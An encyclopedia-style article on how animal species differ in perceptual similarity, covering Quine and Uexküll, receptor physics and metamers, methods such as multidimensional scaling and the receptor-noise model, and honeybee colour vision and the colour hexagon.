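# How animal species differ in what they perceive as similar

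## Similarity, the senses and the question that species differences raise

Perceptual similarity is the degree to which an animal treats two things as alike. A bee that has found nectar in one flower goes on to others that resemble it, and a bird that has eaten a foul-tasting caterpillar avoids caterpillars that look like it. Species differ in what they treat as alike because they differ in their sense organs, nervous systems and ways of living. Biologists study these differences to understand how animals find food and mates and detect danger. The differences also matter to philosophers, because if every species sorts the world in its own way, it is unclear whether any of them sorts it along divisions that exist independently of perception.

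Take a blue feather and a patch of blue ink on a colour chart. Zoologists have often recorded animal colours by choosing the chart patch that matched, a practice that comes under attack in *The unsuitability of html-based colour charts for estimating animal colours*, on the ground that human vision differs markedly from that of most animals outside the Old World primates. Human eyes have three types of colour receptor and respond to almost no ultraviolet light. Most vertebrates other than mammals have four types and see into the ultraviolet, according to *Color vision models*, and birds are among them. Suppose the feather reflects ultraviolet and the ink absorbs it. A person sees a perfect match where a bird's receptors give two different sets of signals. Now add a second feather, slightly greener than the first but with the same ultraviolet reflection. The person puts the first feather with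 the ink. The bird may well put it with the other feather. (Only "may", because this is reasoning from receptors, and it takes an experiment with birds to show how birds group the three.)

A similarity space is an arrangement of stimuli in which distance represents how different they are to a given animal or system. In the person's space, the first feather is closer to the ink than to the second feather. In the bird's space, the order would be reversed. Distances in the two spaces have no common unit, so comparing species means comparing which pairs of stimuli are closer than which others. Two spaces can differ because one animal lacks a dimension, as people lack the ultraviolet one. They can also differ because both animals have a dimension but weight it differently. A small change of shape, for example, might matter a good deal to one animal and hardly at all to the other.

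### Why a learner needs a sense of likeness

The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) what a sense of similarity is for and where it comes from. He began with induction, the step from past cases to an expectation about a new one. No new case is exactly like an old one, so a learner has to treat some differences as small. In Quine's example, which the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind* reproduces, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The reward alone doesn't explain this difference, so the animal must already have treated red as more similar to pink than to blue, and circles as more similar to ellipses than to triangles. Without such a prior sense of similarity, all stimuli would seem equally similar to the red circle, and no habit could form.

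An animal can certainly learn some of its similarity spacing, but not all of it. Learning means applying lessons from one case to similar cases, which already requires a spacing, so part of it must be innate. Quine did not think this threatened empiricism, the doctrine that knowledge comes from experience, and he thought behavioural psychologists took the point for granted.

Most possible innate spacings would be useless for prediction, which raises the question of why the actual ones work as well as they do. Quine's answer was natural selection. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he wrote that a sense of similarity that fits the regularities of nature well enough to make simple expectations come true is "presumably" a product of evolution. In a better-known line, he wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong "have a pathetic but praiseworthy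 tendency to die before reproducing their kind", as recorded on the quotation site Quotewise.

These steps are not equally strong. The claim that every learner needs some prior spacing is close to a point of logic, but it leaves open which spacing. The appeal to selection is an empirical conjecture. The blogger at Evolving Thoughts thought Quine was roughly right but objected that animals inherit dispositions to form measures of similarity rather than the measures themselves. If so, two animals of the same species that grow up among different things could end up with different spaces, and some apparent differences between species could be due to upbringing.

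The argument also doesn't specify which successful predictions selection favours, and this gap matters more for comparing species. A bee has to predict where nectar will be, while a hawk has to predict where a vole will run. Selection may give each species its own spacing if success means success at the animal's own tasks, but it may push all species towards similar spacings if the regularities behind successful prediction are much the same for all of them. This question hardly comes up in *Naturalizing Kinds*, where Khalidi describes Quine's innate standards, which science goes on to revise, as common to members of a single species, humans.

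### The tick and its Umwelt

The question had come up long before, in the work of the Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944). He used the German word *Umwelt*, "environment", to mean the world as a species can sense it and act on it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, Uexküll (1934) divided the Umwelt into a perception world, everything the animal perceives, and an effect world, everything it does, and insisted that the two form a single closed unit.

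His example is the tick. After mating, the eyeless female climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her skin's sensitivity to light, and waits. The skin glands of mammals give off butyric acid, and when she smells it, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she has found a mammal, and she searches by touch for a hairless spot and bores in. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and climbs back up.

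The tick's sensing and acting form a loop in which each action changes what she senses, and what she senses triggers the next action. The smell makes her drop, and she lands in the deer's hair. The feel of hair then replaces the smell as her cue and makes her run about until she reaches bare, warm skin, where she stops running and starts to bore into it. Only a handful of the deer's properties enter this loop. Uexküll compared the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. He considered the poverty of her world an advantage because it makes her actions certain.

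Two stimuli are alike for a tick when they lead to the same next step in its behaviour. A mouse and a deer are the same to a waiting tick because both smell of butyric acid. When experimenters offered ticks other liquids behind an artificial membrane, the ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature, so blood and warm water are also the same to a tick when it is feeding.

*A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (Uexkull, 1934), the older English translation of the same book, opens by asking the reader to imagine a soap bubble around each creature in a meadow and to step inside one. Many of the meadow's colourful features disappear, others "no longer belong together but appear in new relationships", and a new world comes into being. Each of these three claims needs separate evidence.

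Differences in what species can sense are the easiest to show. A physiologist can establish, for example, that an animal's eyes have no ultraviolet receptor or that a species of tick has no eyes.

Species that sense different properties may still group the same things in the same way. A dog that knows its owner by smell and a child who knows the same person by sight may sort the people in a room identically. Two birds with the same receptors, however, could group berries differently because one eats the berries and the other eats the insects on them. Most disputes over species differences are about grouping, and evidence about grouping has to come from what animals do with stimuli.

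The claim that species *live in different worlds* is of another kind. Uexküll called the belief in a single world containing all living beings an illusion, and *Where Is Ethology Heading?* quotes him as holding that there are "as many worlds as species". He thought an animal's Umwelt was cut out of its surroundings, but that those surroundings were themselves only the human Umwelt. His view draws on the philosophy of Immanuel Kant, in which the mind shapes whatever it knows. But as *The Kantian background of Uexküll’s notions of time and space* explains, Kant also held that a world exists independently of any mind, though nobody can know anything more about it. A Kantian can therefore accept many worlds of appearance and one unknowable world behind them. No experiment on animal perception can settle whether that is right, so one can accept everything Uexküll observed about ticks and still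 think that a tick and a deer live in the same wood.

Uexküll also rejected Darwinian biology, so anyone who explains an Umwelt by natural selection is combining his concept with a theory he did not accept. Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, traces how Uexküll came to reject the view of animals as machines.

### Receptors, opponent coding and metamers

Colour shows most plainly how sense organs constrain grouping. A photoreceptor is a light-sensitive cell in the eye, and its spectral sensitivity is how strongly it responds to each wavelength of light. Once the cell has absorbed a photon, the photon's wavelength makes no further difference to the response, as *Color vision in insects* sets out. In effect the cell multiplies the amount of light at each wavelength by its sensitivity there and adds up the results:

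response = Σ (light at wavelength λ × sensitivity at λ)

A photoreceptor's output is a single number, which cannot carry both the wavelength and the intensity of light. Physiologists call this the principle of univariance. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates it with three lights, each of one wavelength. One is at the receptor's peak sensitivity, and the other two are on either side of the peak, where sensitivity is half the maximum. If the light at the peak has an intensity of 50 units and the other two have 100 each, the receptor's response to every light is 50 (50 × 1 at the peak and 100 × 0.5 on either side). An animal with only this receptor could not tell the three lights apart.

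A second receptor type might have sensitivities of 0.8 at the shorter wavelength, 0.4 at the first receptor's peak and 0.1 at the longer wavelength. Its responses to the three lights would be 80, 20 and 10, and the ratios of these to the first receptor's responses would be 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Making a light brighter raises both receptors' responses but doesn't change their ratio, so comparing them separates wavelength from intensity, which neither receptor could do alone. This is why colour vision, as *Horse vision through two lenses* defines it, requires at least two receptor types with different sensitivities and some later stage that compares them. The best-understood form of comparison is opponent coding, in which signals from one receptor type excite a nerve cell and signals from another inhibit it. *Visual opponent mechanisms and spectral responses in non-primate vertebrates* reviews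 the evidence for it across vertebrates.

A dichromat's colour vision rests on two receptor types, a trichromat's on three and a tetrachromat's on four. Most people and most insects are trichromats, though insects have different receptors from people. However many types an animal has, some physically different lights, called metamers, will excite all of them identically, so the animal cannot tell those lights apart. *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors* treats the existence of metamers as a main principle of colour measurement. A rough count shows that they must be common. If a spectrum is described by its intensity at 31 wavelengths, one every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, a trichromat's eye reduces those 31 numbers to three. That leaves 28 independent ways of altering the spectrum without changing any receptor's response. A fourth receptor type would leave 27.

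The feather and the ink were metamers for the person but not for the bird. The bird has a finer version of the human color space only if each human sensitivity curve is a weighted sum of the bird's curves. Otherwise, each species has metamers that the other can separate. The same is true of a person and a bee, which both have three receptor types.

Researchers can calculate how strongly a stimulus excites each of an animal's receptor types from the animal's spectral sensitivities and the spectra of the stimulus, its background and the illumination. These responses give the stimulus a position in a receptor space. *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances* describes the procedure, along with a widely used model in which random noise in the receptors limits which colours an animal can distinguish. The receptor space is calculated before any test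 of behaviour and is only a partial guide to the similarity space. If two lights excite every receptor identically, no later stage of the nervous system can recover the difference, but an animal may also ignore a difference that its receptors register. *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* stresses that the light-sensitive proteins in an eye do not by themselves predict how an animal sees colours, because the circuits behind the receptors reshape the signals.

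### Two views of what selection aims at

Quine's argument left open whether selection should pull species apart or together. There are two answers.

According to the local-tuning view, selection fits each species' similarity space to its own tasks rather than to a common target. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) defend a version that also covers artificial neural networks. They argue that what an animal represents is a compromise among many constraints: its surroundings, its sense organs, what its body can do, its goals and the energy it can spend. More detail is not always better. A human would need a brain about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as sharply as the centre of gaze, and an animal trying to dodge a fast-moving object gains little from a slow, sharp picture of it. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*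 takes the related position that perception always starts from some organism's point of view, so there is no all-seeing view against which to judge the others.

If this is right, species should agree partially, to the extent that their constraints overlap. Distant relatives that face similar problems should arrive at similar spaces, much as photoreceptor systems evolved several times independently. Species that share a habitat should still differ if their bodies or needs differ. The differences should be systematic and useful to the animals. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would come to represent things as a human does.

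On the shared-structure view, similarity spaces differ but tend to capture the same groupings in the world. This view fits well with the idea of a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines as a grouping that follows the structure of nature and does not depend on what people want or do. Members of such a group have many properties in common, so an animal that detects a few of them can predict others. Very different animals should therefore benefit from finding the same groups, whichever properties they sense. The tick's cues, for example, are peculiar to her, but in an ordinary wood they pick out mammals, a group that any zoologist recognises.

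On the shared-structure view, species should agree even where their needs differ. An animal using echoes and an animal using light should sort solid objects in roughly the same way. Species should differ most in judgements that depend closely on the receptors, such as fine judgements of hue or pitch, and less in judgements of whole objects. Bosch and colleagues argue against a stronger form of this view, which they call Universality. It holds that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best representation of the world, and that any differences between them are error or noise. The shared-structure view is weaker because it allows two species to disagree about how similar many things are and still draw the same main boundaries.

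Many findings fit both views. Echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all detect a solid obstacle, and Bosch and colleagues accept that some basic features may be common to all animals. They attribute this to overlapping needs, since every animal that moves has to avoid obstacles, while a defender of shared structure attributes it to the obstacles themselves. The two views make different predictions about species whose needs differ. If pigeons sort pictures of chairs and cars much as people do, though pigeons have never had a use for the distinction, local tuning would struggle to explain it. Shared structure would be harder to defend if two species with nearly the same receptors and surroundings grouped the same objects differently, in ways that suited their different diets.

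Each side can also explain away evidence against it. When two species sort things alike, one side can look for a need they share, and when they sort differently, the other can say that one of the animals lacked the information to do better. Both explanations are legitimate, but a prediction only counts as a test if somebody has worked out the animals' needs, and what their senses can detect, before looking at how they sort.

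## How researchers measure what an animal finds similar

Because animals can't describe how similar two stimuli seem to them, researchers infer it from which stimuli an animal can tell apart, which it treats as interchangeable, which it mixes up, or how its nerve cells respond. These measures can give different results for the same animal.

### Thresholds and generalization

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference an animal can reliably detect. The experimenter rewards the animal for choosing one of two stimuli, then makes the two more and more alike until its choices fall towards the 50% correct expected from guessing. Researchers usually place the threshold at 75% correct, according to Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio (2003), in *Animal colour vision*. In the parts of the spectrum where honeybees discriminate best, they can distinguish two lights that differ by only 4.5 nanometres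 in wavelength, with 70% of choices correct.

Experimenters testing colours also have to make sure that the animal isn't just choosing the brighter stimulus. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) describes a classic experiment from 1914 in which Karl von Frisch ruled this out for bees. He fed bees on a coloured card, then took away the food and set the card among as many as thirty greys, from light to dark. One of the greys should have matched the card for an animal that goes by brightness alone, but the bees still picked out the colour.

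A threshold is the smallest difference an animal can detect. Kelber and colleagues warn that thresholds can't measure how similar two stimuli seem to an animal that always tells them apart. People, for example, never confuse orange with red or blue, but orange looks more like red than like blue.

Generalization tests measure how readily an animal carries a learned response over to a new stimulus. In Quine's example, a rewarded response to a red circle carries over more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The experimenter trains the animal on one stimulus, then presents new ones without reward and records how readily it responds to each. A broad spread of responses means that the animal treats many stimuli as equivalent, either because it can't see the differences or because it sees them and ignores them. Telling these explanations apart also requires a threshold test, which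 measures the smallest difference the animal can detect.

The spread also depends on training. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues report that bees trained to tell a rewarded colour from an unrewarded one generalise more narrowly than bees trained on a single colour. Training against a second colour can also shift the peak of the response. In one experiment, bees preferred a new colour to the rewarded one because the new colour lay further from the unrewarded colour. Their choices therefore reflect expected reward as well as similarity, since no new colour can be more similar to the rewarded colour than that colour is to itself.

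### From confusions to a map

In matching-to-sample, the animal sees a sample and then has to pick the same stimulus from several options, as macaques have done with colours. The researcher records the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each sample and a column for each choice. Suppose a monkey that has just seen teal picks teal on 80% of trials, green on 15% and red on 5%. Its mistakes suggest that it sees teal as more similar to green than to red.

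They could also mean that the monkey just likes green. A common correction uses the errors in both directions:

similarity of i and j = √(p_ij × p_ji / (p_ii × p_jj))

Here p_ij is the proportion of trials with sample i on which the animal picks j. If a preference for green multiplies the animal's chances of choosing green whatever the sample, the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The task has to be hard enough that the animal makes mistakes. If a monkey always matches correctly, p_ij is zero for every pair of different colours, and the researcher learns nothing about which colours are closer.

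Multidimensional scaling turns a table of pairwise dissimilarities into a similarity space, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between towns. A computer represents each stimulus as a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. The researcher tries one dimension, then two, then three, and stops when another dimension hardly improves the fit. The method doesn't label the axes, so the researcher has to work out what they represent.

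Backhaus, Menzel and Kreißl (1987), in *Multidimensional Scaling of Color Similarity in Bees*, measured how similar free-flying honeybees find twelve coloured discs. Each bee learned to find sugar water at one colour. The experimenters then removed the food, showed the bee all twelve discs on a board that they rotated between tests, and counted its approaches to each disc for three minutes. Each colour was the rewarded one for six or seven bees.

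The counts become distances in two steps. Suppose bees trained to disc k make 12% of their choices at disc i and 4% at disc j. Between these two alone, they chose i 75% of the time. On a normal distribution, 75% corresponds to 0.67 standard deviations, and the method takes this as the amount by which j is further from k than i is:

z = d(k, j) − d(k, i)

Each comparison gives only a difference between two distances, but twelve discs provide 660 comparisons for estimating just 66 distances, so errors tend to average out. The researchers used twelve discs at once instead of running hundreds of separate two-disc tests. To check this shortcut, they tested some pairs both ways, and the results did not differ significantly.

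Two dimensions were enough to describe the distances. A third improved the fit a little but matched no property of the discs that the researchers could identify. One of the two axes followed saturation, which is how strong rather than pale a colour is (correlation −0.83), and the other followed hue (0.92). The distances fitted best with a city-block metric, which adds up the differences along the axes, so two discs that differ by 3 on one axis and 4 on the other are 7 apart. Human colour distances fit the ordinary straight-line rule, which would give 5.

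The bees ignored brightness, although the brightest disc was more than ten times as bright as the dimmest. Yet when bees move towards light, they can distinguish intensities that differ by 13.5%. A bright disc and a dim one of the same hue may therefore be nearly identical to a bee looking for food but quite different to a bee heading for the light. This matters for any comparison between species, because a bee's similarity space depends on the task.

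Backhaus later wrote the two axes as weighted sums of the excitation E of the bee's short-, medium- and long-wavelength receptors, which Kelber and colleagues give as:

A = −9.86 E_S + 7.70 E_M + 2.16 E_L

B = −5.17 E_S + 20.25 E_M − 15.08 E_L

The weights in each line add up to zero, so raising all three excitations by the same amount changes neither A nor B. This is opponent coding, inferred only from where bees chose to fly. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues caution that behaviour is a poor guide to the neural wiring behind it, so this result doesn't show that bees have nerve cells that compute A and B.

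The method is also limited because the distance from i to j always equals the distance from j to i, while animals' choices need not be symmetrical. Backhaus and colleagues worked in the blue-green range partly because bees' choices there are nearly symmetrical. Bees' choices in the violet-blue range are less symmetrical, so a single map would fit them less well.

### Comparing patterns of nerve-cell activity

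Researchers can also record from the brain instead of measuring behaviour. They present each stimulus, record how strongly each of many nerve cells responds, and compare the lists of responses for every pair of stimuli. A common measure of dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between the two lists, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. The table of these values for all pairs is called a neural dissimilarity matrix.

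Such a table makes it possible to compare species whose brains have no cells in common. No cell in a pigeon corresponds to a particular cell in a monkey, but if both animals saw the same forty pictures, both tables have the same 780 pairs. The researcher ranks the pairs from most to least alike in each animal and correlates the two rankings. This also gets round the lack of a common unit of distance, since only the order counts. (Researchers who compare neural networks sometimes ask for less, namely whether each stimulus has the same nearest neighbours in both systems.)

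A high correlation between two brains may reflect only a broad division of the stimuli. If half the pictures show faces and half show fruit, the neural matrices of two brains that both separate faces from fruit will correlate well even if they differ on everything within each group. The result also depends on where the electrodes are, because cells early in the visual pathway may group stimuli differently from cells further along. Researchers need to check a neural matrix, like a receptor space, against a behavioural test before calling it a similarity space.

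### Predicting thresholds from receptor noise

Training animals on hundreds of pairs takes months, so many biologists calculate thresholds instead. For colour, they usually use the receptor-noise-limited model, which Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio published in 1998. A photoreceptor's signal fluctuates even in steady light, and the model predicts that an animal detects a colour difference only if the difference is large enough to distinguish from this noise. The model assumes that the animal compares signals from its receptor types by opponent coding, that it disregards differences in brightness alone, and that noise in the receptors, not later in the nervous system, limits which colours it can tell apart.

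For an animal with two receptor types, the formula is:

distance = |Δf1 − Δf2| / √(e1² + e2²)

Δf1 is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the amounts of light that receptor type 1 catches from the two stimuli. Δf2 is the same for type 2, and e1 and e2 are the standard deviations of the noise. If one stimulus is simply twice as bright as the other, both Δf values are log 2 and the subtraction removes them. The bottom line is the standard deviation of the noise in that subtraction, since the variances of independent noises add. The distance is therefore a number of standard deviations, as *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances* explains, and the usual threshold is 1. (The logarithms are a later refinement. The 1998 version was linear, and the two agree for colours close to the background.)

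For example, suppose two species look at the same two berries, and the noise is 0.05 in every receptor type. In the first species, one receptor type catches about 10% more light from the riper berry and the other about 2% more, so the Δf values are 0.10 and 0.02. The distance is 0.08 / 0.0707, or about 1.13, which is just above threshold. The second species has differently tuned receptors, and its Δf values are 0.06 and 0.05. The distance is 0.01 / 0.0707, or about 0.14, so the model predicts that this species sees no difference in colour. Both of its receptor types catch more light from the riper berry, but by nearly the same amount, so that berry looks slightly brighter at most.

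With three receptor types, the formula compares every pair:

distance² = [e1²(Δf2 − Δf3)² + e2²(Δf1 − Δf3)² + e3²(Δf1 − Δf2)²] / [(e1e2)² + (e1e3)² + (e2e3)²]

The weights make comparisons between quiet receptors count for more than comparisons involving noisy ones. If the second species had a third receptor type, with the same noise and a Δf of −0.04, its distance would rise from 0.14 to about 1.56, and it should be able to tell the berries apart.

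The weak point is e, which researchers usually estimate by dividing the noise in a single cell by the square root of the relative number of cells of that type. This assumes that pooling cells averages out the noise. The single-cell figure often comes from another species. According to *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor*, the honeybee was the only invertebrate in which anyone had measured it, so the spider calculations use the bee's value. A wrong value can reverse a conclusion. If the noise in the berry example were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the first species' distance would drop from 1.13 to 0.57, and neither species could tell the berries apart by colour.

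### Uneven spaces and large distances

The model's predictions for pale colours seen against grey fit the thresholds measured in several insects, birds and mammals. *Colour thresholds in a coral reef fish* (Champ, Vorobyev and Marshall, 2016) also reports a good match in a triggerfish, *Rhinecanthus aculeatus*.

The model was less accurate in a wider test of the same species. Green, Guevara and colleagues (2022), in *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish*, hid squid under one odd-coloured dot among many others that varied in brightness. They defined the threshold as the colour difference at which a fish found the dot within 30 seconds on half its trials. The model predicts a threshold of 1 everywhere, but the average thresholds that the researchers could measure, at five places in colour space, ranged from 0.69 to 5.79. The fish had most trouble noticing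 increases in saturation when the colours were already strong, and they were usually better at noticing a change of hue. Doubling the model's assumed noise still left thresholds ranging from 0.41 to 2.92. So the fish can easily see a difference of a given size in one part of the calculated receptor space but miss a difference of the same size in another.

Large distances are even less certain, because just-detectable steps may not add up, so a distance of 20 may not be twice a distance of 10. Santiago, Green and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does conspicuousness scale linearly with colour distance?* They showed triggerfish two odd dots of the same hue and recorded which one the fish pecked first. At small distances, the fish favoured the dot that differed more from the surrounding dots. At larger distances the preference levelled off, and the fish showed no significant preference between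 two greens at distances of 11.6 and 15.5. Santiago and colleagues advise caution above about 10. The levelling off may not be entirely perceptual, because a hungry fish has little reason to prefer one of two obvious dots. Even so, the experiment does not support ranking animals' colours by distances of 15 or 20.

Researchers also need a rule for combining steps in different directions. The noise model uses straight-line distance, but Backhaus and colleagues found that city-block distance worked better for bees. Kelber and colleagues point out that both rules fit bees' thresholds almost equally well. Threshold data therefore don't show which rule to use for widely separated stimuli, which matter most in comparing species.

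A badly chosen set of stimuli can make an experiment's results misleading. Ordinary screens emit no ultraviolet, and colour charts with even steps for people have uneven steps for other animals. For example, six colours from green to blue might look evenly spaced to people, while a bird finds the first four nearly identical and the fifth very different. A bird trained on the first colour would then respond to the fourth but not the fifth. It would seem to have a colour category with a boundary between them, even though the uneven spacing alone would explain the result. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues complain that researchers usually just assume that their stimuli look different to bees. It is safer to measure the spectra, calculate the spacing for the animal's receptors and then check it with threshold tests.

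Wood tiger moths may be a real case like the feather and the ink. *Genetic colour variation visible for predators and conspecifics is concealed from humans* applied the noise model to the moths' colours as people, blue tits and the moths themselves would see them. The model predicted that the birds and the moths could see colour differences between genetic types that people could not. The calculation used the same noise value, 0.05, for the most abundant receptor type in each species, and it assumed equal numbers of each receptor type in the moth because nobody knew the real ratio. The predictions for birds and moths still need to be tested on the animals.

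## Bees and the colours of flowers

Biologists have studied colour vision more closely in the honeybee than in any other animal outside the primates. The bee's eye has three types of colour receptor, which Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues report are most sensitive at 344 nanometres (ultraviolet), 436 (blue) and 544 (green). Bees distinguish wavelengths best near 400 and 500 nanometres. The sensitivities of neighbouring receptor types overlap there, so a small change in wavelength raises one receptor's response and lowers the other's. Bees have no red receptor, so deep red light should look black to them. Recordings from more than 40 species of bees and wasps show very similar peak sensitivities.

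### The colour hexagon

In *The colour hexagon*, Chittka (1992) devised a receptor space for animals with three receptor types. Like any receptor space, it works even for species whose brains nobody has examined.

The calculation starts with the amount of light that each receptor type catches from a flower, divided by the amount it catches from the background. Call this ratio P. Eyes adapt to their surroundings, and Chittka assumes that they adapt until the background drives every receptor type at half its maximum. The excitation of a receptor is then

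E = P / (P + 1)

This gives an E of 0.5 for the background, where P is 1, and 0.8 for a flower that sends the receptor four times as much light. E never quite reaches 1, however bright the flower is.

Next, draw three arrows from a central point at 120 degrees to one another, with blue pointing straight up, ultraviolet down to the left and green down to the right. Each arrow is as long as the excitation of its receptor type. Adding the arrows end to end gives the flower's position:

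x = (√3 / 2) × (E_green − E_UV)

y = E_blue − (E_UV + E_green) / 2

No arrow can be longer than 1, so all positions lie inside a hexagon whose corners are one unit from the centre. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between their positions, which is at most 2.

A white petal that absorbs ultraviolet might send the blue and green receptors four times as much light as the leaves behind it, but send the ultraviolet receptor only as much as the leaves. The excitations are then 0.5 for ultraviolet and 0.8 for blue and green, which puts the petal at x = 0.26, y = 0.15. That is 0.30 from the centre, in the blue-green direction. If a second white petal reflects ultraviolet as well, all three excitations are 0.8 and the arrows cancel. This petal sits at the centre with the leaves, so it has no colour in the bee's receptor space. Both petals look white to a person, but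 they are 0.30 apart in that space.

Bees can confuse colours that people easily tell apart if the colours differ only at the red end of the spectrum. For example, a purple petal may reflect the same light as a blue one, plus some light beyond 600 nanometres. The bee's receptors hardly respond to this extra light, so the two petals look nearly the same to it.

Adding the same amount to all three excitations changes neither x nor y, as with the axes that Backhaus derived from bees' choices. A colour still moves if it gets much brighter than the background, because the receptors saturate. If the first white petal were a hundred times brighter, its excitations would all be about 0.99 or more, and it would be less than 0.01 from the centre. People also see very bright colours as washed out.

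The hexagon does not specify how the brain weights the three signals. Chittka showed that the output of any opponent mechanism can be calculated from x and y if its weights add up to zero. Different pairs of mechanisms keep the same colours distinct but stretch some parts of the map and squeeze others. Two species with identical receptors could therefore have the same hexagon and still differ in which of two flowers they perceive as more like a third.

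### Testing the hexagon on bees and wasps

In *Opponent colour coding is a universal strategy to evaluate the photoreceptor inputs*, Chittka, Beier and colleagues (1992) compared such calculations with the choices of bees and wasps. They count nine species, but two of these are honeybee workers and honeybee drones. The others include a stingless bee, two solitary bees, a hornet and a digger wasp. In most experiments, the insects learned that a hole in the middle of a coloured disc led to their nest. The experimenters then blocked the way in, showed the insects that disc with one or more others, and counted how often they chose each. They used these counts to rank the colours by similarity to the learned one.

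The researchers tried 1,007 ways of combining the receptor signals and checked how well each reproduced the insects' rankings. In nine of the ten data sets (the stingless bees had been tested both at food and at the hive), the best model used two opponent mechanisms and no brightness signal. In the tenth, a model with an added brightness signal did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Plain hexagon distance was almost always second or third best, which is a good result for a measure with no adjustable weights, because the researchers had adjusted the weights in the competing models to suit each species.

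The data are too coarse to show whether the weights differ in ways that suit each insect's life. Chittka had suggested that evolution could adapt opponent coding to a species' needs in this way, and one would expect it on the local-tuning view. The best-fitting weights for the hornet, which hunts other insects, were almost the same as those for honeybee workers, while the weights for the stingless bee depended on where it was tested. No group's best-fitting weights differed significantly from those of more than two other groups. The smallest data set, for the digger wasp, had only 298 choices, and since nobody had recorded from that wasp's receptors, the researchers used those of a solitary bee.

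Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues are less satisfied with the hexagon, accepting that it roughly fits the choices at nest entrances but reporting that it failed to predict how sensitive honeybees are to different wavelengths. Because it assumes that receptor responses saturate, it also implies that bees should get worse at detecting some very strong colour contrasts, but they didn't in experiments with large blue and green targets. The receptor-noise model, which uses logarithms instead, predicted those results best. The hexagon is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two colours a bee will find closer to a third, but small differences in its distances are weak evidence.

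Evidence for opponent coding also comes from the brain. *Chromatic processing and receptive-field structure in neurons of the anterior optic tract* (Mota, Paffhausen and Menzel, 2024) reports recordings from 72 nerve cells in a tract that leads to a higher visual area of the honeybee brain. Colour-opponent cells were the most common kind, and they typically responded in opposite ways to ultraviolet and to blue or green light.

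### How training and distance change what looks alike

What a bee treats as alike may change between morning and afternoon, even though its receptors stay the same. In *Color Difference and Memory Recall in Free-Flying Honeybees* (Dyer and Garcia, 2014), six honeybees first learned to find sugar water at turquoise cards, with only grey cards as the alternative. Psychologists call this absolute conditioning, because the animal learns one colour by itself. After 30 trials, the bees chose turquoise over a yellow card, 0.23 hexagon units away in colour, on 95.8% of visits. When the alternative was only 0.06 units away, they chose turquoise 51.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

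The same bees then made another 60 choices between the two similar colours, with sugar water at one and plain water at the other. After this differential conditioning, which took three to five hours, they chose correctly 81.7% of the time. They had treated the two colours as equivalent after the first kind of training, even though they were able to tell them apart.

The bees may not have relied on colour alone. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues warn that long training on similar papers encourages bees to use any other cue that works, such as how strongly each paper excites the green receptor. Dyer and Garcia used fresh papers for the tests, which removed any scent left by earlier visits but not differences in how strongly the papers excite that receptor. Even so, the jump from 51% to 82% is a reason for caution when comparing species. If one animal learned a colour by itself and another learned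 it against a close alternative, the second would seem to have finer colour vision even if their eyes and brains were identical.

When Dyer and Garcia retested the bees over the following days, four of the six got significantly worse at the fine discrimination. Six other bees that only had to tell turquoise from yellow showed no such decline. Each retest began with a few rewarded landings on turquoise alone, which may have interfered with the memory, though Dyer and Garcia think this unlikely. A flower that offers no nectar but resembles one that does could benefit, because a bee that has learned the difference may be fooled again days later.

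Distance also affects how well bees can tell flowers apart. In experiments that Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues review, bees could use a disc's colour only when the disc spanned at least 15 degrees of their view. They could detect smaller discs, down to 5 degrees, but only if the disc differed from the background in how strongly it excited the green receptor. For a flower two centimetres across, colour vision would work within about 8 centimetres, and bees would have to rely on the green receptor alone from there out to about 23 centimetres. If two flowers of this size have quite different colours but excite the green receptor equally, they can therefore look alike to a bee 20 centimetres away and clearly different at 5 centimetres.

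### Did bees adapt to flowers?

Bees depend on flowers for food, so it seems natural that their eyes evolved to tell flowers apart. Chittka and Menzel (1992) tested this idea quantitatively in *The evolutionary adaptation of flower colours and the insect pollinators' colour vision*. They measured the light reflected by 180 flowers from Israeli plants whose main insect visitors are bees and wasps. Flower spectra tend to have steps, where reflection rises or falls steeply over a short range of wavelengths. These steps clustered near 400, 500 and 600 nanometres, and bees discriminate wavelengths best near the first two.

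Chittka and Menzel then asked which three receptor types would separate these flowers best. They moved the peaks of simulated receptors along the spectrum and, for each set, added up the hexagon distances between all pairs of flowers. When they held one or two receptors at typical bee positions and moved the rest, the best peaks were 330, 430 and 550 nanometres. When they moved all three in steps of 20 nanometres, the best set was 320, 440 and 560. A typical bee set of 340, 430 and 540 gave 97% of that set's total distance.

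The calculation itself could have produced such a close match. To check, the researchers repeated the simpler version with 200 coloured glass filters and cards in place of flowers, and found no optimum. The match therefore depends on something about flowers.

However, the scores are sums of distances, so they rise as much when two flowers that no bee would confuse become more different as when two nearly identical flowers do, and a bee needs the second kind of improvement. The scores also rely on large colour distances, which are less reliable than small ones.

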